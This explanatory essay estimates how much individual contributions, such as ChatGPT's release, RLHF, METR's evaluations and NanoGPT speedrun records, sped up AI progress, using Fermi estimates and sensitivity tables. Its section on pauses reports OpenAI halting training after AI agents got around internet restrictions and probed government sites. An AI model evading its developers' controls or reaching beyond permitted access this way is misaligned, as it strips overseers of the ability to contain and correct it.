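The critic replied that the $10 billion would hasten advanced AI more than most AI spending, because a good part of it would go directly towards building human-level AI. The critic guessed that this money was three to five times as harmful per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies, but the multiplier doesn't include that possibility.

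The multiplier came from an older guess, which the critic called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress a tenth as much as a dollar spent on human-level AI. Suppose that $10 billion of a $300 billion total went to the frontier before ChatGPT, and that half of ChatGPT's extra $10 billion did too. Counting each applied dollar as a tenth of a frontier dollar, the original total is worth $39 billion of frontier spending and the extra money is worth $5.5 billion. Each extra dollar is then about four times as harmful as the average dollar, as the critic said, and effective investment rises by 14%. With an elasticity of 0.3, one year at that level speeds up progress by about two weeks.

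But in this example, applied spending accounts for $29 billion, or about three-quarters, of the $39 billion counted as advancing the frontier. If it contributes nothing, the extra $5 billion raises frontier spending by half, and one year at that level saves nearly seven weeks. The estimate therefore depends more on how much applied spending contributes than on whether ChatGPT attracted $8 billion or $12 billion.

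Soon after the original estimate, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. If the raised estimate is $15 billion, Christiano's conversion gives a speedup of ten days to three weeks.

Even $15 billion is small compared with later spending. OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to accounts reported by 钛媒体. The accounts don't show how much it would have spent without releasing ChatGPT. But if the release brought all later spending forward by one to four weeks, and OpenAI's research budget triples every year, as its spending on computation does, the release would have added between $400 million and $1.55 billion to that budget in 2025 alone. Across all the large developers and several years, the added spending could easily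 pass $10 billion. The critic's dollar figure may therefore be too low even if Christiano's number of weeks is right, because the time saved depends on the percentage rise in spending, and total spending has grown enormously.

### The release or the method behind it?

Christiano's figure of one to four weeks is for the effect of releasing ChatGPT. The critic wanted to attribute most of that effect to RLHF, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3.

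Others gave more credit to the free and convenient chat window. One person disagreed because they had tried an earlier OpenAI model for conversation and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI had trained the earlier model on examples that people wrote or rated highly. It used RLHF for a newer model, released a few days before ChatGPT. Comparing these two models may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between them. Christiano thought the improvement from RLHF was real but modest.

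His better evidence was Anthropic, which he said had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research without attracting attention. Anthropic kept the chatbot quiet deliberately, though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. So a company could have the method without causing a rush of investment, and much of the effect came from OpenAI's decision to offer its chatbot free to everyone. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is between half a week and two weeks.

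Christiano later added a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is 3.3 days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

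If everyone in a field of 5,000 contributed equally and progress rose in proportion to effort, three years of one person's work would speed up progress by about five hours. Christiano was therefore counting himself as roughly fifteen average researchers. In a field of 1,000, which may be closer to the number working on the frontier at the time, he would count as three. His estimate is much larger than a headcount would give, even though he had argued that a single researcher is only a small part of the field.

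### GPT-3

Christiano thought that if people who cared about safety had accelerated AI, they had done so mostly by training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He thought the field persistently overrated clever ideas and underrated spending more money on larger models. GPT-3 helped correct this sooner than might otherwise have happened.

Christiano thought that some people who cared about safety had built GPT-3 deliberately, expecting it to be a big advance in capabilities, and that it was not a side effect of safety research. He considered such deliberate work a much more plausible source of acceleration than accidental help from safety researchers. Someone arguing with him thought that some of the best ideas came from safety researchers. Christiano answered that they did have more interesting ideas than making models larger, but that most of those ideas seemed irrelevant to progress.

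Nobody in the discussion estimated how many days GPT-3 sped up AI progress. That depends on how long other developers would otherwise have waited before training models that large. Suppose GPT-3 made the whole field scale up six months sooner. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency tripling, computation accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, so the field would be about three and a half months ahead. If others were only a month behind, it would be 18 days ahead. Either figure is probably larger than the few days attributed to Christiano's own work, which supports his view that deliberate capabilities work matters more than by-products.

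Some of that lead would have disappeared later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, also from 2023, Christiano argues that spending more now makes it harder to keep increasing spending. A developer that buys all the available chips can train a bigger model next year, but the next increase has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that may need new factories. He thinks higher investment in the past would clearly have made progress slower by 2023.

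He estimates this effect for language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. If better agents speed up AI by one day now, he guesses that they will slow later progress by half a day, because somebody will already have made the easy improvements. He is open to anything from zero to 0.9 days for this later loss. The net speed-up is therefore half a day, with a range from about two hours to a full day.

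This discount varies by kind of work. Christiano points out that it must average zero across all kinds, because moving everything forward by a day brings advanced AI one day closer. He expects areas with little investment, such as agents in 2023, to lose more of their initial speedup than average, and improvements in the quantity and quality of chips to add to later progress. Halving every project's effect would therefore be a mistake.

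### METR

The effect of METR's tests is harder to estimate, because they measure AI and don't directly improve it. METR's best-known result is a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. Publishing such results could help developers improve their systems or persuade investors to spend more.

Barnes gave METR's reasoning in a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said METR had discussed the danger at length, but it had only about ten researchers while the companies it evaluated were spending billions, so either it made little difference to their progress or its staff were astonishingly good. The simple share-of-effort method gives a speedup of 17.5 hours a year for ten people in a field of 5,000, or about five hours with an elasticity of 0.3.

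She also proposed a market test. If METR's evaluations substantially accelerated the companies, METR should be able to sell the evaluations for very large sums. OpenAI's 2025 research budget works out to about $53 million a day, so an evaluation that saved OpenAI a week would be worth roughly $370 million. Barnes acknowledged the objection that companies might irrationally spend too little on evaluations. Another problem is that a company has little reason to pay for something METR publishes for free, particularly if its competitors benefit equally.

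Her other evidence is about how companies could use METR's work. METR had released too few tasks to train a model on, although a company could use them to check whether its training was working. METR was also about as good as the companies at getting the most out of their models, or slightly better, and her impression was that the companies already knew roughly what METR found. This makes a large direct contribution to research unlikely.

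One critic thinks Barnes underestimates METR's contribution and accuses her of judging people's influence by how many of them there are, much the same mistake she had pointed out to Christiano in 2021. The critic gave no estimate in days.

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more specific case that METR's graph of AI agents' performance on long tasks has probably increased venture funding for AI. As evidence, it quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They cited METR's finding that the length of these tasks was doubling about every seven months. The post also compares the graph to Moore's law, a forecast of progress in computer chips that became a target because companies feared falling behind it.

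A commenter replied that METR published the graph only in March 2025, too late to affect models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The commenter also thought that AI progress depends on computation and research, not on what people believe about a curve. The publication date rules out an effect on those earlier models, but it doesn't affect the post's argument about 2026. The second point doesn't answer that argument either, because investors' beliefs help determine how much computation companies can buy.

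In his estimate for ChatGPT, Christiano equated each extra 1% of total AI investment with speeding AI up by about three days, so METR's graph would have to raise the total by a third of 1% to bring AI forward by one day. On the critic's figures, a third of 1% was $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion in 2023, and it would be much more now. One quotation from a venture capital firm is far too little evidence that the graph had an effect of that size. But if the graph did persuade many investors, the effect could easily exceed the five hours from METR's research labour.

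Christiano also expected investment to be the main channel. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the team that later became METR, he argues that recent progress had not depended much on researchers knowing in detail what models could do. Better information could still attract money, but the people pushing AI hardest were already running short of chips and trained staff, so getting more people interested would speed up progress less than proportionally. He guessed that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, without estimating either in days.

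### How large is a single discovery?

The Transformer has an estimate based on data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to the performance of published language models. It used the fitted model to calculate how much more computation older designs would need to match a Transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The median estimate was 7.2 times as much, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The study equates this with about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

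With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a 7.2-fold gain equals about nine months of total progress. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply that replacing the LSTM gave a much larger gain, 352-fold at the scale of training in 2023. That would equal about two years and two months of progress. The estimates probably differ partly because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

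Both figures describe how far the field would fall behind without the Transformer or any substitute, so neither is a speed-up in the counterfactual sense.

Christiano provides some evidence about how soon others would have found chain-of-thought prompting. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, so the first of them was at most about two months ahead of the others. OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. The technique didn't spread widely at first, which Christiano attributes to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. Someone who later made it popular could therefore have had more effect than any of its inventors.

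### The published figures

There don't appear to be any published estimates, even from 2025 or 2026, of how many days sooner advanced AI will arrive because of a particular benchmark, dataset or company. People sometimes don't estimate this number even when they are seriously considering the harm of speeding up AI. In 2023, a grant-maker who expected a programme of AI measurement to bring superhuman AI closer surveyed 47 experienced people working on AI risk. The grant-maker asked them whether the programme would be good or bad overall, but not how much sooner it would make superhuman AI arrive.

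Christiano used similar assumptions to estimate the figures for ChatGPT and for his own work, so they are not fully independent. He had also worked on the method that the critics were blaming. He was open about the weakness of these guesses, and nobody has published a more careful calculation.

| Case | Figure | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing ChatGPT, all effects | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano's overall guess | His judgement of what would have happened without the release |
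| ChatGPT's effect on investment | 1 to 2 weeks; under a week if the rise lasts one year | Christiano's conversion of a 2% to 5% rise | ChatGPT attracted about $10 billion |
| The same, with the critic's multiplier | 3 to 10 weeks | Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks, multiplied by 3 to 5 | Much of the money went to the frontier |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | A few tenths of a percent of progress over the period | He contributed far more than an average researcher |
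| Better language-model agents | Half a day for each day gained at first | Christiano's guess in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* | Easy improvements now leave fewer for later |
| The Transformer | Nearly 2 years of algorithmic progress | Computation saved, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Nobody would have found a substitute |
| GPT-3 | None | Christiano's argument about larger models | Others would have been slower to scale up |
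| METR's evaluations | None | Barnes's share of effort and market test, against critics' arguments about ideas and investment | Whether the results changed what investors and developers did |

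## Can the effect of a single contribution be measured?

Nobody can rerun the past few years without ChatGPT, so its effect on AI progress will probably remain a guess. Smaller contributions sometimes leave a much better record of their effects, and the best record comes from a contest.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Everyone in the NanoGPT speedrun uses the same eight chips and the same data to train a small language model, but they can change most of the training method. Anyone who beats the record publishes the new code, so each contribution has a date, an author and a measured speedup. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 people set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two.

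METR's July 2026 estimate of about 16 hours of labour for each 1% gain comes partly from interviews. Two prolific contributors described six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records METR could check. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of labour costs very roughly $2,500. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

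METR considers these figures highly uncertain. One of the six records took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, about fourteen times as much labour for each 1%. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which equals nearly a third of its total for all contributors. The labour needed for each 1% stayed steady as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This implies a β close to zero, meaning that ideas barely became harder to find, but METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

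The contest gives some support to Barnes's objection that headcounts hide large differences between people. The top ten contributors account for 90% of the speedup, so each of them contributed about 25 times as much as each of the others on average. Some of that advantage came from arriving early, when contributors could still add well-known techniques at about $200 per 1%. The number of records someone set is a poor guide to how much they contributed. The two people METR interviewed set 30% of the records but produced only 12% of the speedup.

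METR wanted the human price so that it could compare people with AI agents. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 on improving a record from March 2026. After METR reran the results to remove lucky timings, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the human price. If people can gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

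Agents can also be an expensive way to make progress. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to cut the record on a related track by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At an assumed $3 an hour, each 1% cost $21,000, though the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

METR suggests comparing people who have AI help with people who don't, and the team of five could test their reasoning tool the same way. They could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of contributors and see whether that half needed fewer hours for each 1%. Since the labour behind individual records varies widely, they would need many contributors. The test would measure how much the tool helps with the speedrun, but frontier developers might never use it.

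### Why a day of progress doesn't cost $760

If each 1% gain is worth 3.3 days of algorithmic progress, then at the speedrun's price a day of progress at the frontier would cost about $760, and a year about $277,000. That is less than the $300,000 METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher, which would mean that one new graduate could double the world's pace of algorithmic progress. This is absurd, given that OpenAI alone spent about $53 million a day on research and development in 2025.

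Suppose instead that the 5,000 people in the running example each earn $300,000 and together produce a year of progress every year. Each day of progress then costs $4.1 million in salaries, about 5,400 times the speedrun price.

Progress takes much less labour in the contest than at the frontier. From January 2025, contributors put in about 1,070 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job, and training efficiency almost doubled each year. At the frontier, thousands of people perhaps triple it each year.

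Testing an idea takes little time or money. A full training run takes less than two minutes, and one contributor tried about thirty ideas in three days over Christmas before finding one that worked. The two people METR interviewed each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR points out that frontier developers, by contrast, may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a new method helps.

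Many of the ideas also came from elsewhere. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions account for about 14% of the gain. They made up a larger share of later records, reaching a third of those from January 2025 onwards, but an invented idea took about eight times as much labour per 1% improvement as a borrowed one. These labour figures leave out the work of developing the borrowed ideas in the first place, and a frontier developer gains nothing from an idea it already uses.

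Other gains may not carry over to a larger model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, considers some of the innovations unlikely to scale. For example, a particular learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, may work only at one model size. But the overall gains looked similar when contributors tried them on a model twelve times as large.

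Optimizers, the methods that adjust a network's weights during training, show how hard it is to measure the effect of a single contribution. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. Some trained models with fewer than a billion parameters 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A 1.4-fold gain is equivalent to 112 days of algorithmic progress and a 1.1-fold gain to 32 days, and frontier models are much larger still. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the advantage persists if researchers adjust the learning rate and other settings properly for each model size. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a matrix-preconditioned optimizer.

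*How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's summary of recent records, led to an argument about whether the post itself would speed up AI. One reader opposed publishing anything that advanced capabilities research, however trivially, and thought a good post did more harm than a bad one. The contributor, who had been tinkering with language models outside work for six months, expected the leading companies to be far ahead and compared worrying about the post to worrying that a school chemistry lab would encourage nuclear weapons. Someone else thought AI was more like biology, where a bright student could plausibly find something new, but agreed that the speedrun was unlikely to help well-funded companies much.

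These explanations may not account for the whole gap. Suppose that a third of the gains are new ideas, that a tenth of those work in frontier models, and that half of what remains is new to the leading companies. Only the first figure comes from data. A day of frontier progress then costs $46,000, still only about a ninetieth of $4.1 million. Either much less of the work transfers than this, or each improvement at the frontier is far harder to find and test. We can't tell which from the contest, because it doesn't record what large developers adopt or what they already know. We also can't tell from it how soon somebody else would have set the same record.

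### Removing past inventions

In an ablation study, researchers remove one invention from a finished model, train the model again and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The table converts some of their results into days of algorithmic progress, again assuming that efficiency triples each year.

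| Invention | Gain in efficiency | Days of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a change to what each artificial neuron computes | 1.17× | 52 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44× | 121 |
| AdamW in place of a simpler optimizer | 1.67× | 170 |
| Rescaling values before each layer's main step, not after it | 1.87× | 208 |

These figures are very large for single inventions. SwiGLU comes from a paper with one author, and 52 days is far more than the few days Christiano guessed for his own three years of work. But 52 days would be the true effect only if the gain were the same in frontier models and nobody had found a substitute.

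Gains measured separately also overstate the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built an older-style Transformer without four of the newer components. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. That is equivalent to 421 days of progress if each component is credited separately, but 95 days for all four together. The researchers suggest that modern components suit one another, so removing one from a modern model does more harm than lacking it did in older models. The discrepancy is smaller when individual training runs are compared without first fitting a trend across model sizes. The measured difference is then 2.7 times, or 330 days.

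The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Many smaller inventions account for the remaining 12%.

That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The benefit of both changes grows with scale, and the 2023 models used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. When they vary by 25% the assumed difference between how LSTMs and Transformers improve with scale, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a less careful version of the test gives a wider range. The finding that the two large changes account for most of the progress is more certain than the total, because it holds in every case.

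Because effects grow with scale, a contribution's effect can also increase long after the work is finished. By the same extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 77-fold with the computation available in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. In the small experiments, it was about 8-fold at the easier of two targets and 29-fold at the harder one. Anyone who measured the Transformer's value in 2017 would have badly underestimated its later effect.

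Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence about scale but offer another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have more and more computation. If computation had grown more slowly, they might have looked for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example of dependence on scale, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training computation T like this:

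C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms (A) speed up progress only while A is smaller than computation (T). Once A is larger, a further 1% gain in algorithms does not speed up progress until computation catches up, and by then somebody else may have found the same improvement. Under the usual formula, C = A · T, the gain would help immediately.

An ablation usually overstates the effect of a method that saves computation, because it removes the method without adding a substitute. But it can understate the effect of a method that makes large models possible. Patel and Han argue that many inventions were valuable mainly because they kept larger training runs stable or within memory limits. Removing such a method from a tiny model may do little damage, even though a frontier developer could not train its best model without it.

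### What a few big successes do to an average

Suppose 99% of projects bring AI forward by 0.1 days and the other 1% by 60 days. The average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 60, or about 0.7 days. That is seven times the typical result, and the rare successes account for 86% of the total.

A modest sample would give the wrong average. A researcher who measured 50 of these projects perfectly would have a 61% chance of seeing no big success, and in that case would report an average of 0.1 days. With exactly one big success in the sample, the average would be 1.3 days. The researcher would need about 300 projects for a 95% chance of including at least one big success.

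Dividing the field's progress by its headcount gives an average of this kind, because the total includes the Transformer and everything else that worked unusually well. If the contributions of five-person teams followed the same pattern, an average of 8.8 hours would mean about 76 minutes for a typical team. Applying Christiano's elasticity would reduce that to 22 minutes.

If the team has no idea whether they will make a major discovery, they should use the average rather than the typical figure, because the average includes the small chance that they will. But they are building a tool to check arguments, so they are less likely to find the next Transformer than a group that is looking for one. If the chance of a 60-day success is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average falls from 0.7 days to 0.16. Nobody has good data on that chance for a project like theirs.

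The speedrun would be a misleading guide to how large the effect of a single contribution can be, because the contest fixes the data and keeps the model small. This rules out the kinds of changes that mattered most in the history of language models. None of the records after January 2025 cut the training time by more than 8%, so progress in the contest came from many small steps.

### Pauses as natural experiments

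Another approach is to watch what happens when a contributor stops. A large-scale example is OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

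If all of OpenAI's research had stopped and nobody made up the lost time, its own models would be 11 days late. The delay to the frontier could be much shorter. If companies learn freely from one another and OpenAI supplies 30% of the field's progress, the frontier would fall behind by 3.3 days. If companies keep their methods secret, a pause by the leader would delay the frontier by 11 days if its closest rival is a month behind, but by only two days if the rival is two days behind. A pause by any other company would not delay it. Measuring the delay could show how much the leading companies depend on each other's work, which would help estimate the effect of any published method.

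Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the delay, and outsiders would struggle to make one. Suppose new frontier models typically arrive 30 days earlier or later than the trend. Researchers would then need about 30 similar pauses to detect an 11-day delay with reasonable confidence, and about 330 to detect a 3.3-day delay. By comparison, the study of scientists' deaths covered 452 cases.

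OpenAI's September pause is not a clean case for measuring a change in the pace of progress. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it was the company's second halt in three months. After the first, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August while smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The weeks before the September pause are therefore a poor baseline for normal progress. Anthropic is also a poor comparison, because it too had recently paused training, as Fortune (2026) reported in early September.

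The release of GPT-6 Astra doesn't help measure the delay, because Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) shows that it came out in early September, before the pause began. To use a later model, outsiders would have to know when OpenAI had planned to finish it. OpenAI also moved its training offline after the pause, so a later model might be late because of the new precautions as much as the lost days. And OpenAI paused because its agents had become capable enough to get around its controls, which is more likely to happen when progress is fast. Fast progress before or after a pause could therefore hide the delay.

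OpenAI could learn more from its own records. Its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code had been falling by about 0.156 a year in 2026, so 11 lost days would leave it about 0.005 higher than expected. OpenAI might notice that if it tracks the loss closely. It could also count the experiments it postponed and check how many it later caught up on. These checks would measure the delay to OpenAI's own models, but the effect on everybody else would still be uncertain.

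Even a short pause at a large company removes much more work than a small project adds. If 1,500 of the field's 5,000 people stopped work for 11 days, the field would lose 45 person-years, nine times what the team of five would add in a year.

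## How far do the figures move when the assumptions change?

A full estimate multiplies the team's share of the field by everything that scales it up or down:

speed-up (in days) = 365 × (team / field) × relevance × e × persistence × (1 − replaceability discount)

The estimate is for one year of work. Persistence and replaceability usually reduce it, so it is simplest to leave them out at first and see how the other three factors affect it.

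| Case | People in the field | Relevance | e | Speed-up from the team's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 6 seconds |
| Central | 5,000 | 10% | 0.4 | 21 minutes |
| High | 1,000 | 100% | 0.8 | 1.5 days |

In the low case, the field includes a large part of the wider research community, and the reasoning tool is nearly useless to the frontier. In the high case, the field is only a narrow core, and an hour on the tool is equal to an hour of frontier research. All three values of e are generous, since most of the estimates discussed earlier lie between 0.1 and 0.3. With Forethought's median of 0.15, the central case would be 8 minutes.

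The high case is 20,000 times the low one. If that were the real uncertainty, the calculation would hardly be worth doing.

### Why multiplying the extremes goes too far

Suppose each range is a central 90% interval, so that each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high values is one in 8,000. The speed-up could also pass 1.5 days in other ways, for example if a very high relevance made up for an ordinary elasticity, but the total chance of passing 1.5 days is still only about one in 230.

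Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying cautious values of several independent inputs gives a result more cautious than any of them. Here, multiplying the 95th percentiles of three inputs gives the 99.6th percentile of the speed-up.

The combined interval is easier to find with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The field's size varies by a factor of 50, relevance by a factor of 100 and e by a factor of 4. The natural logarithms of these factors are 3.91, 4.61 and 1.39. If each input follows a bell curve on a log scale, the widths combine like this:

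√(3.91² + 4.61² + 1.39²) = 6.20

The combined 90% interval runs from 40 seconds to 5.5 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The upper end is roughly 500 times the lower, since e^6.20 is about 490 (e here is the mathematical constant, not the elasticity). The median is below the central case's 21 minutes because 5,000 people is a little under the midpoint between 1,000 and 50,000 on a log scale.

Narrowing the range from 20,000-fold to 500-fold depends on the assumptions about shape and independence, and the team has no data for either. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya argue that analysts should avoid default distributions where they can. Someone who knows only the lowest and highest possible values of an input doesn't know that the middle is more likely than the ends. On that view, if the team can defend only the limits of its ranges, it should report 6 seconds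 to 1.5 days. But the team probably knows more than the limits, since few people would find a relevance of 100% as believable as 10% for a tool that checks arguments.

### Which factor matters most

Each factor's share of the variance on a log scale is its squared width divided by the sum of all the squared widths. The third column of the table below shows how the central case's 21 minutes changes when one factor is changed at a time. The last column also includes persistence and replaceability.

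| Factor | Range | Speed-up if only this changes | Share of variance, three factors | Share of variance, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1% to 100% | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours | 55% | 46% |
| People in the field | 50,000 to 1,000 | 2 minutes to 1.8 hours | 40% | 33% |
| e | 0.2 to 0.8 | 11 to 42 minutes | 5% | 4% |
| Persistence | 0.1 to 1 | 2 to 21 minutes | – | 11% |
| 1 − replaceability discount | 0.2 to 1 | 4 to 21 minutes | – | 6% |

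Economists have studied the elasticity far more than relevance, but the elasticity matters least here. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace computation. Even if such work gave an exact value of e, the three-factor interval would shrink only from 490-fold to about 420-fold, whereas knowing the relevance exactly would shrink it to about 60-fold.

This ranking depends on the ranges, which are judgements. One of Whitfill and Wu's models implies that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments. Lowering the bottom of the range for e from 0.2 to 0.05 to allow for that would raise e's share from 5% to 17%, but e would still come third.

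Christiano also thought relevance was the main point of dispute. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he guessed that safety researchers who ignore side effects advance capabilities about 10% as much as they would if they were trying to. He thought others in AI safety would put the figure at about 100%, or about 1,000% for the alignment work they considered good. These three figures span as wide a range as the table gives for relevance.

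Relevance is also the easiest factor for a team to investigate. The team can ask whether anyone at a frontier company uses the tool, how often, and what they would use otherwise. A few dozen honest answers might narrow the estimate more than another decade of data on research productivity.

### Adding persistence and replaceability

Persistence could be as low as 0.1 if the field and its supply of chips grow quickly, or as high as 1 if they stop growing. The share of the work that nobody else would have done might be 0.2 in a crowded area and 1 for a project that nobody else would attempt. Multiplying by central values of 0.3 for persistence and 0.5 for this share reduces the 21 minutes to about 3.

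Multiplying all the extremes now gives a range from a tenth of a second to 1.5 days, a factor of a million. The combined 90% interval spans a factor of only about 900, from 4 seconds to just over an hour, with a median of 2 minutes. Adding two uncertain factors widened the interval less than twofold but cut the median to a seventh of its earlier value.

So the team can't tell whether its direct effect on research is seconds or minutes, but the effect is very probably less than a day, because even the high case is only a day and a half. For the effect to reach a month in a field of 5,000, with an e of 0.4 and no later discounts, the relevance factor would have to be about 205, which means the tool would have to save every frontier researcher more than seven hours a week. A general coding agent might save that much time, but software for checking arguments almost certainly would not.

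### Assumptions that move together

The variance calculation treats the inputs as independent, but they aren't. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes ignoring dependence as one of the most harmful habits in risk analysis, and recommends calculating bounds when nobody knows how the inputs are related.

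The relevance factor depends on the size of the field, because it is defined as the value of an hour on the tool relative to an average hour in the field. Suppose a core of 1,000 people does all the useful work, and an hour on the tool is worth 2% of one of their hours. If the team counts 5,000 people instead, the average hour is worth a fifth as much, and the tool's relevance rises to 10%. If it counts 50,000, the relevance is 100%. The estimate is 21 minutes in all three cases.

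Much of the apparent uncertainty about the field's size disappears if the team measures relevance against the same people it counts. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of field size and relevance narrows the three-factor interval from a factor of 490 to about 90. A correlation of −0.5 would widen it to about 1,800.

For a tool that saves researchers time, the estimate may not depend on the size of the field. If every frontier researcher saves one hour out of 1,800 in a year, the speed-up is 1.9 hours with an e of 0.4, whether there are 1,000 researchers or 50,000. The team then needs to know how many hours the average researcher saves, including the many who never use the tool.

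A higher elasticity makes a lead fade faster as the field grows. If half of progress comes from algorithms, an e of 0.8 implies a research elasticity (λ) of 1.6, which is already hard to believe. With that λ, only 2.5% of the initial gain remains after the field grows tenfold, so the high case falls from 1.5 days to 53 minutes. Even if algorithms produced all progress, so that λ was also 0.8, the high case would fall to 5.6 hours. An estimate that combines the highest e with perfect persistence therefore assumes the field has stopped growing.

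AI labour increases the denominator too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did 26% of the work across the field and the team had no such help, the field's 5,000 people and their AI would do the work of about 6,800 people, and the central case would fall from 21 minutes to 16. The same article estimates that once AI systems match experts at research, at today's running costs, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. With a million as the denominator, the team's central case would be 6 seconds, the same as its current low case.

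### Counting the same discount twice

Each factor involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so it is easy to count the same fact twice. Suppose the team sets relevance at 10% because frontier companies already have good substitutes for 90% of what the tool offers, then applies a 50% replaceability discount for the same reason. The second discount is a mistake, and it cuts the estimate from 21 minutes to 10.5.

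The elasticity, e, must also match the field it is applied to. A value based on staff at a few companies, who have most of the chips, may be wrong for a field of 50,000 people, most of whom have few or none.

### The median or the mean?

The three-factor estimate has a median of 15 minutes and a mean of 88. With all five factors, the median is 2 minutes and the mean is 18. The mean is higher because the speed-up can be many more minutes above the median than below it. Each additional uncertain factor increases the ratio of mean to median. A few big successes raise the average of many projects in the same way, but here the spread comes from uncertainty about a single project.

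A similar gap caused an argument about Froolow's *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay that estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe by combining uncertain steps. Its headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean (calculated on odds), while the arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%. A commenter defended the arithmetic mean with the example of a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability under 10%, which would lead someone to refuse the bet. Froolow answered that both averages are only summaries and that people should look at the whole distribution.

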